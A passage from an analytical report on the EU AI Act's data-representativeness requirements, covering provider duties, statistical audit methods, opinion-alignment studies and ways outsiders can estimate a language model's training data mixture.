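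Documents that the tool looks up while it works, such as an employer's earlier job advertisements, are also hard to classify. They resemble what the Act calls input data, the data from which a system produces an output, and deployers are responsible for the input data they control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a related gap. Article 10 presumes a finite dataset that a provider can examine before release, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, keeps acquiring new data while it works. Providers must manage a system's risks throughout its life, but their duties on data mostly end at release.

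### Who supports which reading

Most writers who give practical advice on Article 10 use some form of the narrow reading. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for a similar case, a recruitment system that uses another firm's model without fine-tuning it. Their checklist applies the data governance duties in Article 10(2) to the test data alone. Providers using it check whether those data reflect the expected applicants for each job in gender, age, disability, ethnicity and education, and whether the sample is still large enough when split into groups. They also check whether they have assumed that similar qualifications from different countries are equivalent. The CV-screening company would have to do this for German, Polish and Portuguese degrees.

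*Governance-as-Code* (2026), which translates the Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that software can check, assigns responsibility according to what each company controls. A company that builds on another's model documents the fine-tuning data, the data it uses to shape the model's behaviour and the documents the system looks up. For the model itself, it largely relies on the maker's documentation, which it passes on.

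*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) comes closest to defending the broad reading. It considers a system that decides on admissions to higher education and is built on a general-purpose model, and concludes that using such a model does not change the duty to have data governance suited to the intended purpose. This is weak support, because a company could treat its own fine-tuning and test data just as it would without a general-purpose model and still ignore the pretraining corpus. The European Commission's summary of Article 10 goes further, applying the requirements to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems". But the summary is non-binding, and it adds that this holds even where no model is trained, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6.

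No official guidance settles the matter. The Commission's published answers to common questions explain when a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider, but do not address pretraining data under Article 10. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, the series of firms between a model's developer and the user of a finished product, but there was no sign of them by early December 2026. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification. Even final guidelines would not settle the question for good, because the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

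A technical standard might matter sooner. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes a draft that defines ways to measure representativeness and covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology. Someone could apply these measures to a pretraining corpus, but a standard cannot determine whether the law requires it.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Act gives makers of general-purpose models their own chapter and because few companies that license a model could comply with the broad reading. The second reason does not apply to a developer that uses its own large language model to build and sell a CV-screening tool. Such a firm controls its pretraining corpus, and Punzi and colleagues point out that it must meet both the rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems. If the duty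 depends on control of the data, the developer owes Article 10 duties for the corpus, while a competitor that licenses the same model and sells an identical tool does not. A court could avoid this result by holding that pretraining never counts as training the system, but then a developer could escape Article 10 for most of its data by calling the first stage of training general-purpose.

### What the maker of the model owes

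Article 53 sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
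- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

None of this requires the data to be representative. Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data, whereas Article 53 requires a sufficiently detailed summary of the data. A developer whose corpus is 90% English meets the summary requirement by describing that corpus in enough detail on the Commission's template. The nearest thing to a duty about bias is in Annex XI, which requires the technical documentation to include, where applicable, the developer's methods for detecting identifiable biases in its data. Describing these methods meets the requirement even if they reveal a large bias.

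The CV-screening company would also receive less information than the authorities do. Punzi and colleagues explain that the information for downstream firms, listed in Annex XII, is only part of the technical documentation. It covers the model, its development and the origin of its data only at a high level, and omits the reasons for the main design choices. Developers can also withhold some details as trade secrets. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a standard form for documenting them, largely keeps to the same limits.

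A company that builds on an open model may receive even less. Providers of freely licensed models with public parameters need not prepare documentation for the authorities or for downstream firms, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. They must still publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. But the company can run the model itself, test it without limit and study its internal representations, for instance to see how differently the model represents German and Portuguese applications.

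Article 25 is supposed to fill the gaps. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The CV-screening company might ask for the share of the corpus in each language, or the results of tests on Portuguese text. But its supplier may have thousands of customers and little reason to negotiate with one of them. The AI Office has not yet published the voluntary model terms that the Act encourages for these agreements. Substitutes include contract clauses for public buyers of AI, drafted with the Commission's support. During the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose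 models and to penalise breaches. Older commentary may therefore understate suppliers' duties.

Article 25 can also turn a user into a provider. An employer that instructs a general chatbot to rank applicants gives it a high-risk purpose, and so takes on the duties of a provider, including those in Article 10.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a company the provider of the model as well as of the system. The Commission's criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If the company cannot know or estimate that figure, it uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Suppose that the company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on its 300,000 applications, each 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and goes through them three times. By a common approximation,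 training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10⁸) ≈ 4 × 10²⁰

That is about 1% of the lowest of these thresholds. The company would have to document its fine-tuning data under Article 10 but would have no obligations under Article 53.

The duties under Article 53 are already enforceable, unlike those under Article 10. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same pretraining run as one model, so a version released in late 2026 may still qualify for the later deadline.

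### One corpus cannot match two targets

Suppose that a court adopted the broad reading and took "representative" to mean proportional match. The corpus would then have to match the target population of every high-risk system built on the model, and those populations differ. The total variation distance, which earlier measured the separation between groups, shows how much this matters. For two distributions P and Q and any event A, it is

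TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P and Q be the target populations of two systems, and let D be the distribution of the data. For any event A,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ |P(A) − D(A)| + |D(A) − Q(A)|

because going from one number to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The two terms on the right are at most TV(D, P) and TV(D, Q). Since this holds for every event, it holds for the event on which P and Q differ most, so

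TV(D, P) + TV(D, Q) ≥ TV(P, Q)

At least one of the two distances on the left must therefore be half of TV(P, Q) or more.

For example, suppose one firm uses the model for work that is 90% in English and 10% in Portuguese, and another for work that is 10% in English and 90% in Portuguese. The distance between these targets is 0.8, so every dataset is at least 0.4 from one of them. Half English and half Portuguese is the best compromise, at 0.4 from each. Moving the data from there towards one target takes them further from the other by the same amount. If English makes up 70% of the data, they are 0.2 from the first firm's target and 0.6 from the second's.

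If a regulator allowed a distance of up to t, one dataset could satisfy both targets only if they were no more than 2t apart. A tolerance of 0.05 would accommodate targets of 50% and 60% English but not 50% and 65%. (When the targets are close enough, an equal mixture of the two always works, because it lies halfway between them.)

The argument holds for a dataset of any size, so collecting more text does not help. Giving some documents more weight produces another distribution D, and the same limit applies to it. Adding characteristics, such as country or occupation, can only increase the distance between the targets.

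The problem gets worse with more targets. Suppose 24 companies use the same model, each in a different one of the EU's 24 official languages. The languages' shares of the corpus add up to at most 100%, so at least one language makes up 4.2% of the corpus or less. For the company using that language, the corpus is at least 0.958 from its target, almost the maximum of 1.

The rule on combining datasets in Article 10(3) is little help if the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning data count together. The company's 300,000 applications contain 300 million tokens. Added to a corpus of 15 trillion, they would make up 0.002% of the total and barely change its proportions. If the fine-tuning data count separately, as on the narrow reading, the problem disappears because those data have only one target.

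### Coverage and context

The two-target argument rules out proportional match but not coverage. A dataset that includes every relevant part of P and Q covers both populations, whatever the shares. Group adequacy is also still possible, because it depends mainly on how much data each group has. If a model needs 10 billion words of Portuguese to work well for Portuguese users, a larger corpus can include them, and adding English text does not reduce that amount.

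The two firms in the example have incompatible mixes of English and Portuguese, P(x), but within each language the same relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), may hold for both. What a model learns about how Portuguese sentences continue applies whether Portuguese makes up 10% or 90% of a firm's work. Each firm can also fine-tune the model on data with its own proportions.

This reply requires that the corpus contain enough text from each context, that the context reveal which population is relevant, and that the model use that information correctly. Portuguese text, for instance, does not reveal whether its writer lives in Portugal, Brazil or Angola. Suppose that 70% of people in country A and 20% of people in country B agree with some statement, and that 90% of the relevant text comes from A and the rest from B. If a question did not name a country, a model that reproduced its corpus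 exactly would agree 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% of the time, which is 5 points from the figure for A and 45 points from the figure for B. If the question named country B and the model used that information correctly, it would agree 20% of the time, and the proportions in the corpus would no longer matter.

For the CV-screening company, the training data may lack the employer's context. A model could read a Portuguese CV well and still judge it by the habits of American recruiters, because it learned most of what it knows about good CVs from American text. The company can state in its instructions that the job is in Porto, but it has to test the model to find out how much this changes the rankings.

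### Whose views do models reflect?

Opinion surveys provide a direct test of how well models handle context, because researchers know how people in each group answered. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. They used the Wasserstein distance to compare each model's distribution of answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when they asked the models to answer as members of a particular group. The groups whose views the models reflected worst included widowed people and people aged 65 and over.

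Training after pretraining also skewed the models' opinions. OpenAI models trained further on people's ratings of their answers were closer to the views of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans than models without this training. One of the further-trained models expressed approval of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although the American public was sharply divided. A rule that covered only the pretraining corpus would miss this kind of shift, which comes from a much smaller dataset. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) also found that such training created disparities between English dialects and between the opinions of different countries, though it improved the models' abilities in several languages.

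*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model from Anthropic on 2,556 questions from international surveys. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the question moved the answers closer to those of people there, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the question did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language. So a company cannot assume that a tool working in Portuguese will reflect Portuguese views.

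*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national survey data on cultural values. The values in all five models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When told which country's perspective to take, the three newest models gave answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. Conditioning on context therefore works often enough to weaken the case for proportional match but, as with requests for British English, not reliably enough for a provider to assume it will work.

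Survey answers are an imperfect measure of what a model will do in practice. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered a popular political questionnaire differently when the researchers reworded the questions or let the models reply freely instead of choosing an option. The models in these studies are also at least two years old, and newer ones may use context better. None of the studies involved recruitment, so the CV-screening company cannot use them to determine how a model would rank nurses from Porto.

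## What can be checked when the dataset and the target population are both known?

A company that trains a narrow tool on its own records avoids conflicting targets, because the tool has one intended purpose. Suppose an auditor has all 300,000 of the CV-screening company's applications and a description of the people the company intends to use the tool on. The auditor can check proportional match and coverage directly, but only for traits that appear in both the records and the description.

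### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts by listing the relevant traits and dividing each into categories, since age could be split into two bands or ten. The list should reflect the tool's intended purpose and any known reason why it might work differently for different people. The auditor should settle the traits and categories before anyone sees the results, because a provider who can redraw the age bands afterwards can often find bands that make the dataset look representative.

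The next step is to find reference figures, meaning each category's share of the target population. For countries, the company can use its sales forecast. For occupation and age, it might use national labour statistics, but these describe the workforce, not job applicants. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), a working draft, describes a similar problem in an example based on a Dutch audit. An agency wants to know whether its system for finding fraud in student grants disadvantages some ethnic groups. Public figures on ethnicity by postcode cover all residents, not only the students who receive grants.

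Reference figures also tend to cover one trait at a time, which can leave the shares of combined traits unknown. If 20% of applicants are over 50 and 5% are nurses, nurses over 50 could make up anything from 0% to 5% of applicants.

The auditor compares the shares in the two sets of figures, counts the records in each category and writes down the gaps. The written record also helps the provider meet its duty under Article 10(2) to deal with gaps. A useful entry would record that the dataset contains no Portuguese nurses, that nurses should make up about 4% of Portuguese applicants, and that the company will either buy applications from hospitals or stop offering the tool for nursing jobs in Portugal.

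Existing checklists give the auditor little help with these steps. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into a catalogue of checks. The two checks under fairness in data are whether someone has examined the datasets for representation gaps and whether the sampling ensures balanced representation. Neither has a measure or a threshold, and the second does not define "balanced".

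### Testing the fit

An auditor who knows the category of every record and the exact share of each category in the target population can calculate the mismatch between them. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the company's three countries it is 0.37, so 37% of the applications would have to come from a different country for the dataset to match the target proportions.

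A goodness-of-fit test answers a different question, which is whether chance alone could explain the mismatch if the records were random draws from the target. In the most common version, the chi-squared test, Oᵢ is the number of records in category i, and Eᵢ is the number there would be if the shares matched exactly:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

With three categories, random samples from the target population would give a χ² above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so statisticians usually treat a larger value as evidence of a mismatch. The table applies this rule to three imaginary datasets, where the target is one third from each country.

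| Records | Germany | Poland | Portugal | χ² | Result | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 2.5 | Passes | 0.083 |
| 600 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 25 | Fails | 0.083 |
| 300,000 | 100,800 | 100,000 | 99,200 | 12.8 | Fails | 0.003 |

The datasets of 60 and 600 records have identical proportions, but only the larger one fails the test. The dataset of 300,000 records also fails, although it matches the target almost perfectly. The result depends on the number of records as well as the size of the mismatch, so a provider whose data match the target poorly can pass by testing only a few records.

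A non-significant result does not prove that the dataset matches the target population. To demonstrate a match, a provider has to set a tolerance and show that the data rule out any larger mismatch. If the tolerance is five percentage points and exactly a third of the sampled records are Portuguese, 60 records give a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is too wide to rule out a mismatch of more than five points. The provider needs about 340 records to bring the margin down to five points.

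### How many records a test needs

Even an auditor who holds the whole dataset may need to sample it, because finding out an applicant's occupation can require reading the CV. The number of CVs the auditor must read depends on the number of categories, k, and the smallest distance the auditor wants to detect, t.

The calculation is simplest when all k categories are equally common in the target. The auditor draws n records at random and counts the pairs that share a category. If the dataset matches the target, each pair shares a category with probability 1/k, so the expected count is about n²/(2k). The actual count typically varies from this by about its square root, n/√(2k).

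If the dataset is at a distance t from the target, some categories are too common, and pairs become more frequent. The differences between the dataset's shares and 1/k add up to 2t, ignoring their signs, so their squares must add up to at least 4t²/k. The probability that a pair shares a category is then at least (1 + 4t²)/k, which produces at least 2t²n²/k extra pairs. This excess stands out from the chance variation when

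2t²n²/k > n/√(2k), which means n > √k / (2√2 × t²)

A reliable test needs a few times this number, so it requires on the order of √k/t² records. The order is the same for the least favourable target with unequal categories. With t = 0.05, √k/t² is 4,000 records for 100 categories and 40,000 for 10,000 categories. To find out what is wrong, and not only that something is, the auditor would need to estimate the share of every category. Doing that to the same accuracy takes on the order of k/t² records, or 4 million for 10,000 categories.

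But this figure applies to telling an exact match from a mismatch of at least t. No real dataset matches exactly, and "sufficiently representative" implies that small mismatches are acceptable. The law therefore seems to call for a test that tells an acceptable mismatch, say below 0.05, from an unacceptable one, say above 0.10. That test needs a number of records almost proportional to k, so most of the saving from the square root disappears.

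### Combinations of traits

A dataset can match the target population on each trait separately and still have no one with some combinations of traits. Suppose that the target population is grouped by sex, by age (under 40, or 40 and over) and by whether people have a degree, and that all eight combinations are equally common.

| Combination | Target | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Men under 40, no degree | 12.5% | 25% |
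| Men under 40, degree | 12.5% | 0% |
| Men 40 and over, no degree | 12.5% | 0% |
| Men 40 and over, degree | 12.5% | 25% |
| Women under 40, no degree | 12.5% | 0% |
| Women under 40, degree | 12.5% | 25% |
| Women 40 and over, no degree | 12.5% | 25% |
| Women 40 and over, degree | 12.5% | 0% |

The dataset is half women, half people under 40 and half graduates, which matches the target. Every pair of traits also matches. For example, women with degrees make up 25% of both the dataset and the target. But the dataset has no data on half of the target population, and its distance from the target is 0.5. Only checking all three traits together would reveal this.

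Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. With three countries, two sexes, five age bands and 40 occupations, the CV-screening company has 1,200 combinations. Adding disability (yes or no) and five ethnic groups makes 12,000, of which 4,000 are Portuguese. The company's 30,000 Portuguese applications would average 7.5 per combination. Even if the company had selected them at random, a combination a tenth as common as the average would have a 47% chance of being absent. The chance of missing a group is about e^(−m), where m is the expected number of records from it.

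Some combinations have no records because no such people exist, such as 20-year-old surgeons. An auditor who tests each of 1,200 combinations separately at the 5% level should also expect about 60 false alarms, even if the dataset matches the population. Since an authority could never obtain a full match across every combination, it makes more sense for the provider to list in advance the combinations that matter for the intended purpose, set a minimum number of records for each, and explain why it left out the others. The authority can then dispute that list.

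### Aviation's prescribed distributions

Aviation has the clearest working rule for judging whether data are representative. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to define an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the AI component should work. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidance treats data as representative if developers sampled them from the distribution prescribed for that domain. The guidance suggests goodness-of-fit tests, including chi-squared, but sets no thresholds. Completeness is a separate requirement, which developers check by testing whether the data cover pairs of conditions.

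The rule is not final. EASA (2026) lists a second issue of its guidance from March 2024 and a proposed third issue from 3 June 2026. In November 2025 it also proposed detailed specifications in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 10, and these were still proposals in September 2026.

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried the approach on 1.97 million rows of simulated data for two systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. They first chose a target distribution for each condition. They recommend basing this choice on real flight data if available, then simulations, then a physical argument, then expert judgment. Here they relied on expert judgment and engineering assumptions, and recorded a reason for each choice. For example, they assumed that the time left until two aircraft are closest is uniformly distributed, because a simulation that records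 at a fixed rate produces equal numbers of rows for each second.

The recorded times fitted this assumption very well, but the chi-squared test rejected them however many intervals were used, just as it had rejected the 300,000 applications in the earlier table. An earlier report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, had also found that the test could reject data that visibly matched the target. Stefani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the size of the mismatch, for example with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the dataset has fewer points where the target distribution has many, or with Cramér's V, which they calculate as √(χ²/n).

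Coverage and fit need separate checks, as the altitude data show. The simulated altitude differences between the two aircraft spanned 93% of the operating domain and fell into about 90% of its 100 intervals. But most were within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extended to 2,800 feet in each direction. The divergence between the two distributions was 1.04, and Stefani and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a failure.

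They report a V of 0.17 for altitude and rate it "good", but this figure is probably about ten times too small. Their V for the recorded times is 0.0013, which by their formula implies a χ² of about 3, far too low for the test to reject. Both sets of figures would make sense if they also divided χ² by one less than the number of intervals. Without that division, altitude fails on both measures.

The assessment covers each condition separately, not their joint distribution. The five varying inputs of the horizontal system have 2 billion combinations when divided into the intervals that Stefani and colleagues used, so 1.97 million rows could fill at most 0.1% of them. The dataset in the table of men and women above would pass both checks, because it matches the target population on every single trait and every pair of traits.

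Despite these limits, the aviation rule solves a problem that Article 10 leaves open, because the developer must state a distribution that others can test the data against. The distribution need not match real-world frequencies. Near-collisions are very rare, but a system that prevents them needs data consisting mostly of near-collisions. The CV-screening company could likewise prescribe a larger share for a small group than the group has in the target population. This often lowers the error on that group, and an auditor could test the data against the prescribed share.

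### Pass rates in China and draft standards in Europe

China has numerical rules for training data, but they concern the data's content, not its composition. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's forerunner, a February 2024 technical document called TC260-003, requires people to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of the training data, of which at least 96% must pass. Automated checks must cover a random 10% of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%. A provider must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political offences and ethnic discrimination.

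These rules are easy to apply, and the sample of 4,000 is statistically reasonable. If 96% of the items pass, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, whether the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. But a corpus of only car manuals would pass. The document also asks for several sources for each language and each type of content, which is a weak form of coverage, but it sets no proportions.

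A European regulator could use the method for a different purpose, requiring the provider to draw 4,000 records at random, have people classify them, and compare the result with the prescribed distribution. By the formula above, a sample of that size would be enough to detect a distance of 0.05 across roughly 100 categories.

The European standards that might contain such a rule, prEN 18284 on dataset quality and prEN 18283 on managing bias, are still drafts. An international standard from 2024, ISO/IEC 5259-2, treats representativeness, balance and diversity as separate qualities and offers measures for them. It leaves users to set the passing thresholds, and because it is not a harmonised standard, following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

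### Groups that nobody recorded

All these checks require the auditor to know which group each record belongs to. CVs usually reveal a person's country and occupation, but not their ethnic origin, religion, disability or sexual orientation. Removing such information does not prevent discrimination, because other details can stand in for it. In van Bekkum's example, the student grant system uses only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. All three look neutral, but the agency needs data on ethnicity to find out whether they are related to it.

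The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing these four kinds of data, though not age or sex. People can give explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often cannot obtain it in a valid form. The original AI Act created an exception in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems only. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

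- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- the provider limits re-use and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under strict controls;
- the provider does not pass the data to other parties or give them access;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
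- it records why it needed the data.

Article 4a extends the permission, under the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require them to look for bias. The Commission had proposed a test of necessity, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that both the Council and the Parliament raised it to strict necessity. The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare before Article 10 becomes binding.

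The exception may be narrower than an auditor would like. For high-risk systems, it refers to the duties to examine data for bias and correct that bias, in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), but not to the duty to identify gaps or to the representativeness requirement in Article 10(3). A provider could probably justify counting applicants by ethnic origin to look for bias, since a missing group is a common cause of it. Counting them only to show that the proportions match the target population would be harder to justify.

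Two of the conditions also make the result difficult to confirm. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep out an independent auditor hired by the provider. The duty to delete removes the records behind the totals. The provider can still keep the table of totals, the date and the method, as long as no cell is small enough to identify someone, but an outsider would have to trust that the provider counted correctly.

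Even with this permission, the company would have to get the missing labels by asking applicants about their ethnic origin or inferring it, for instance from names. It would not need to label every record, because a random sample of 1,000 applicants is enough to estimate a 10% share to within about two percentage points. But the estimate will be biased if people from some groups are less willing to answer.

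Inferring people's ethnic origin introduces its own errors. Suppose that a program recognises 80% of a minority from their names and wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to it. If the minority's true share is 10%, the program will report 12.5%, made up of 8% correctly identified and 4.5% wrongly assigned. More than a third of the people it labels as minority members will therefore be labelled wrongly. The company can correct the total if it knows both error rates, but it can learn these only from people whose ethnic origin it already knows.

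### What evidence companies can produce

Most companies would also struggle with the easier parts of such an audit. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025, including data scientists, engineers and four compliance specialists from the audit industry. They asked how the participants' teams would respond to several hypothetical situations, including an upcoming audit.

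Participants said they could produce accuracy checks, basic records of where data came from and some examples of bias tests. Many admitted they would struggle to provide the full documentation. One engineer could show only what the team had tested in the previous month, not what had happened at each step. Several teams often handled the same data, and their notes in code repositories and internal wikis were inconsistent. No organisation reported having a unified set of tools for evaluating bias that would satisfy Article 10. Participants said attempts to fix unfairness rarely had clear criteria for success.

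A larger survey, reported in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), found related problems among 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries, recruited from November 2024 onwards. A lack of documentation was a problem for 41% of them, and 30% reported biased data. People whose teams took steps to ensure fair representation were more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (correlation 0.58). Wang and colleagues suggest that teams take these steps where the problem is most visible. Another possible explanation is that teams find bias only if they look for it, in which case an authority should not be reassured by a provider that reports none.

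Neither group of participants was a random sample. The researchers recruited largely through professional networks, and large organisations were overrepresented. The survey asked about practices and problems, so only the 14 interviews cover what evidence people could show an auditor. Article 10 was not yet binding, and companies may keep better records once it is.

Some of the missing evidence takes little effort to provide if a company collects it from the start. If the CV-screening company stores the employer, country and date with each application, it can produce the table of countries in minutes. If it merged its customers' files years ago and discarded those fields, it may no longer be able to tell which German-language applications came from Germany.

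## What can an outsider verify about a pretraining corpus?

An auditor can at least count the CV-screening company's 300,000 records. But if the company builds its tool on a licensed general-purpose model, most of what the tool has learned comes from a corpus that neither the company nor the auditor has seen. How much they can find out about that corpus depends on the access the model's developer gives them.

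### Five levels of access

Outsiders may have access to the whole corpus, the findings of an auditor who examined it in private, a published summary, the model's weights (its trained parameters), or only the ability to query the model. The table shows what an outsider can learn at each level of access about three meanings of "representative". It leaves out group adequacy, which an outsider would measure on the model, not the corpus.

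| What outsiders have | Proportional match | Coverage | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | Measurable for traits visible in the text | Checkable for the same traits | Refutable, if the crawl and filters are public too |
| A private auditor's findings | The same, for anyone who trusts the auditor | The same | The same |
| A published summary | The developer's word | The developer's word | Nothing |
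| The weights | Rough estimates for broad categories | Some evidence that a large collection is in the corpus | Nothing |
| Answers to queries | Rough estimates for broad categories | The same as for weights, if the answers include word probabilities | Nothing |

An outsider can search an open corpus to show that something is absent. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, needed documents that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the released data for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more, and dropped 156 candidate documents. A critic could use the same method to show that a corpus has no long passage from a particular Portuguese nursing forum. Measuring what share of the writers belong to a given group is harder, because web pages seldom state the writer's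 age, sex or occupation.

An auditor with private access can do the same work, but the public has to trust the auditor, and the auditor has to trust that the developer handed over the corpus it trained on. A few thousand random documents are enough to give good estimates for the larger categories, but the auditor must draw the sample, because a developer could pick a flattering one.

The Act requires a published summary, but outsiders cannot verify it without other information. Meta, for instance, reported that 67% of the training examples for its first Llama model came from Common Crawl, 15% from C4 and 4.5% from books. These figures break the data down by source rather than by the people represented, so nobody can work out from them how much text came from Portugal. Outsiders can sometimes compare such figures with estimates from other files that the developer publishes.

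### Estimating the mixture from a tokenizer

One such file is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most developers build theirs by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this tens of thousands of times to produce an ordered list of merges. Developers of closed models have often published this list so that customers can estimate the cost of their queries.

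Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed how to estimate the languages in the sample from the order of the merges. Suppose the sample mixes English and Portuguese, and α is the English share. Suppose also that "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 characters in English and twice in Portuguese, and "de" 8 times in English and 20 times in Portuguese. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "de", then "th" was at least as common in the mixture:

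30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 8α + 20(1 − α)

This gives α ≥ 0.45. Now suppose the tokenizer merged "qu" (count 1 in English, 12 in Portuguese) before "wh" (10 and 0). Then α + 12(1 − α) ≥ 10α, so α is at most 0.57. Thousands of merges give thousands of these limits, which together narrow the range to almost a point. The limits never fit perfectly because an outsider has to count the pairs in other text of the same kind, so the method picks the mixture that violates them least.

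Hayase and colleagues tested this method on tokenizers that they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. With five kinds of mostly English text, such as books, web pages and code, the error was about 1.3 points, because these differ less in vocabulary. The error for languages rose to about 1.7 points when the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia for tokenizers trained on general web text.

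They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, including 2.3% in Portuguese and 1.8% in German. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, they estimated a non-English share of 3.2%. These figures would be more useful to the CV-screening company than a list of sources, although they do not separate text from Portugal and text from Brazil.

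However, a developer may train the tokenizer on different text from the model. For the first Llama model, the estimate from the tokenizer was 23% books and 11% web text, far from the proportions that Meta reported for the model's training data. Meta also took the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so an outsider who analysed those merges would be studying OpenAI's choices.

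Developers can also withhold the merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows that a tokenizer can work without the ordered list of merges, and Anthropic did not publish its tokenizer for Claude 3. The vocabulary alone still gives some evidence. According to *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), rare tokens, rather than the order of merges, are the best clue to whether a tokenizer's training text included a given dataset.

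### Estimating the mixture from a model's output or weights

An outsider who can only query a model can let it write freely and classify the results. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMSurgeon*, using neutral prompts and a separate program that sorts texts into categories such as web pages, code and books. They measured the program's error rates on texts of known origin and corrected for them.

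The correction works like the one for inferring applicants' ethnic origin from their names, and its accuracy depends on how well the program can tell the categories apart. Suppose the program correctly labels 90% of Portuguese texts from Portugal but also labels 20% of Brazilian texts as coming from Portugal. An error of one percentage point in the observed share then shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points. If the two rates were 55% and 50%, the same error would shift it by 20 points.

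Luo and colleagues tested the method on open models of up to 65 billion parameters and compared their estimates with the developers' published mixtures. With six broad categories, the total variation distance between the two was 0.05 to 0.21. It was about 0.36 with 17 categories, and 0.70 with 87 programming languages, which is too far off to be useful.

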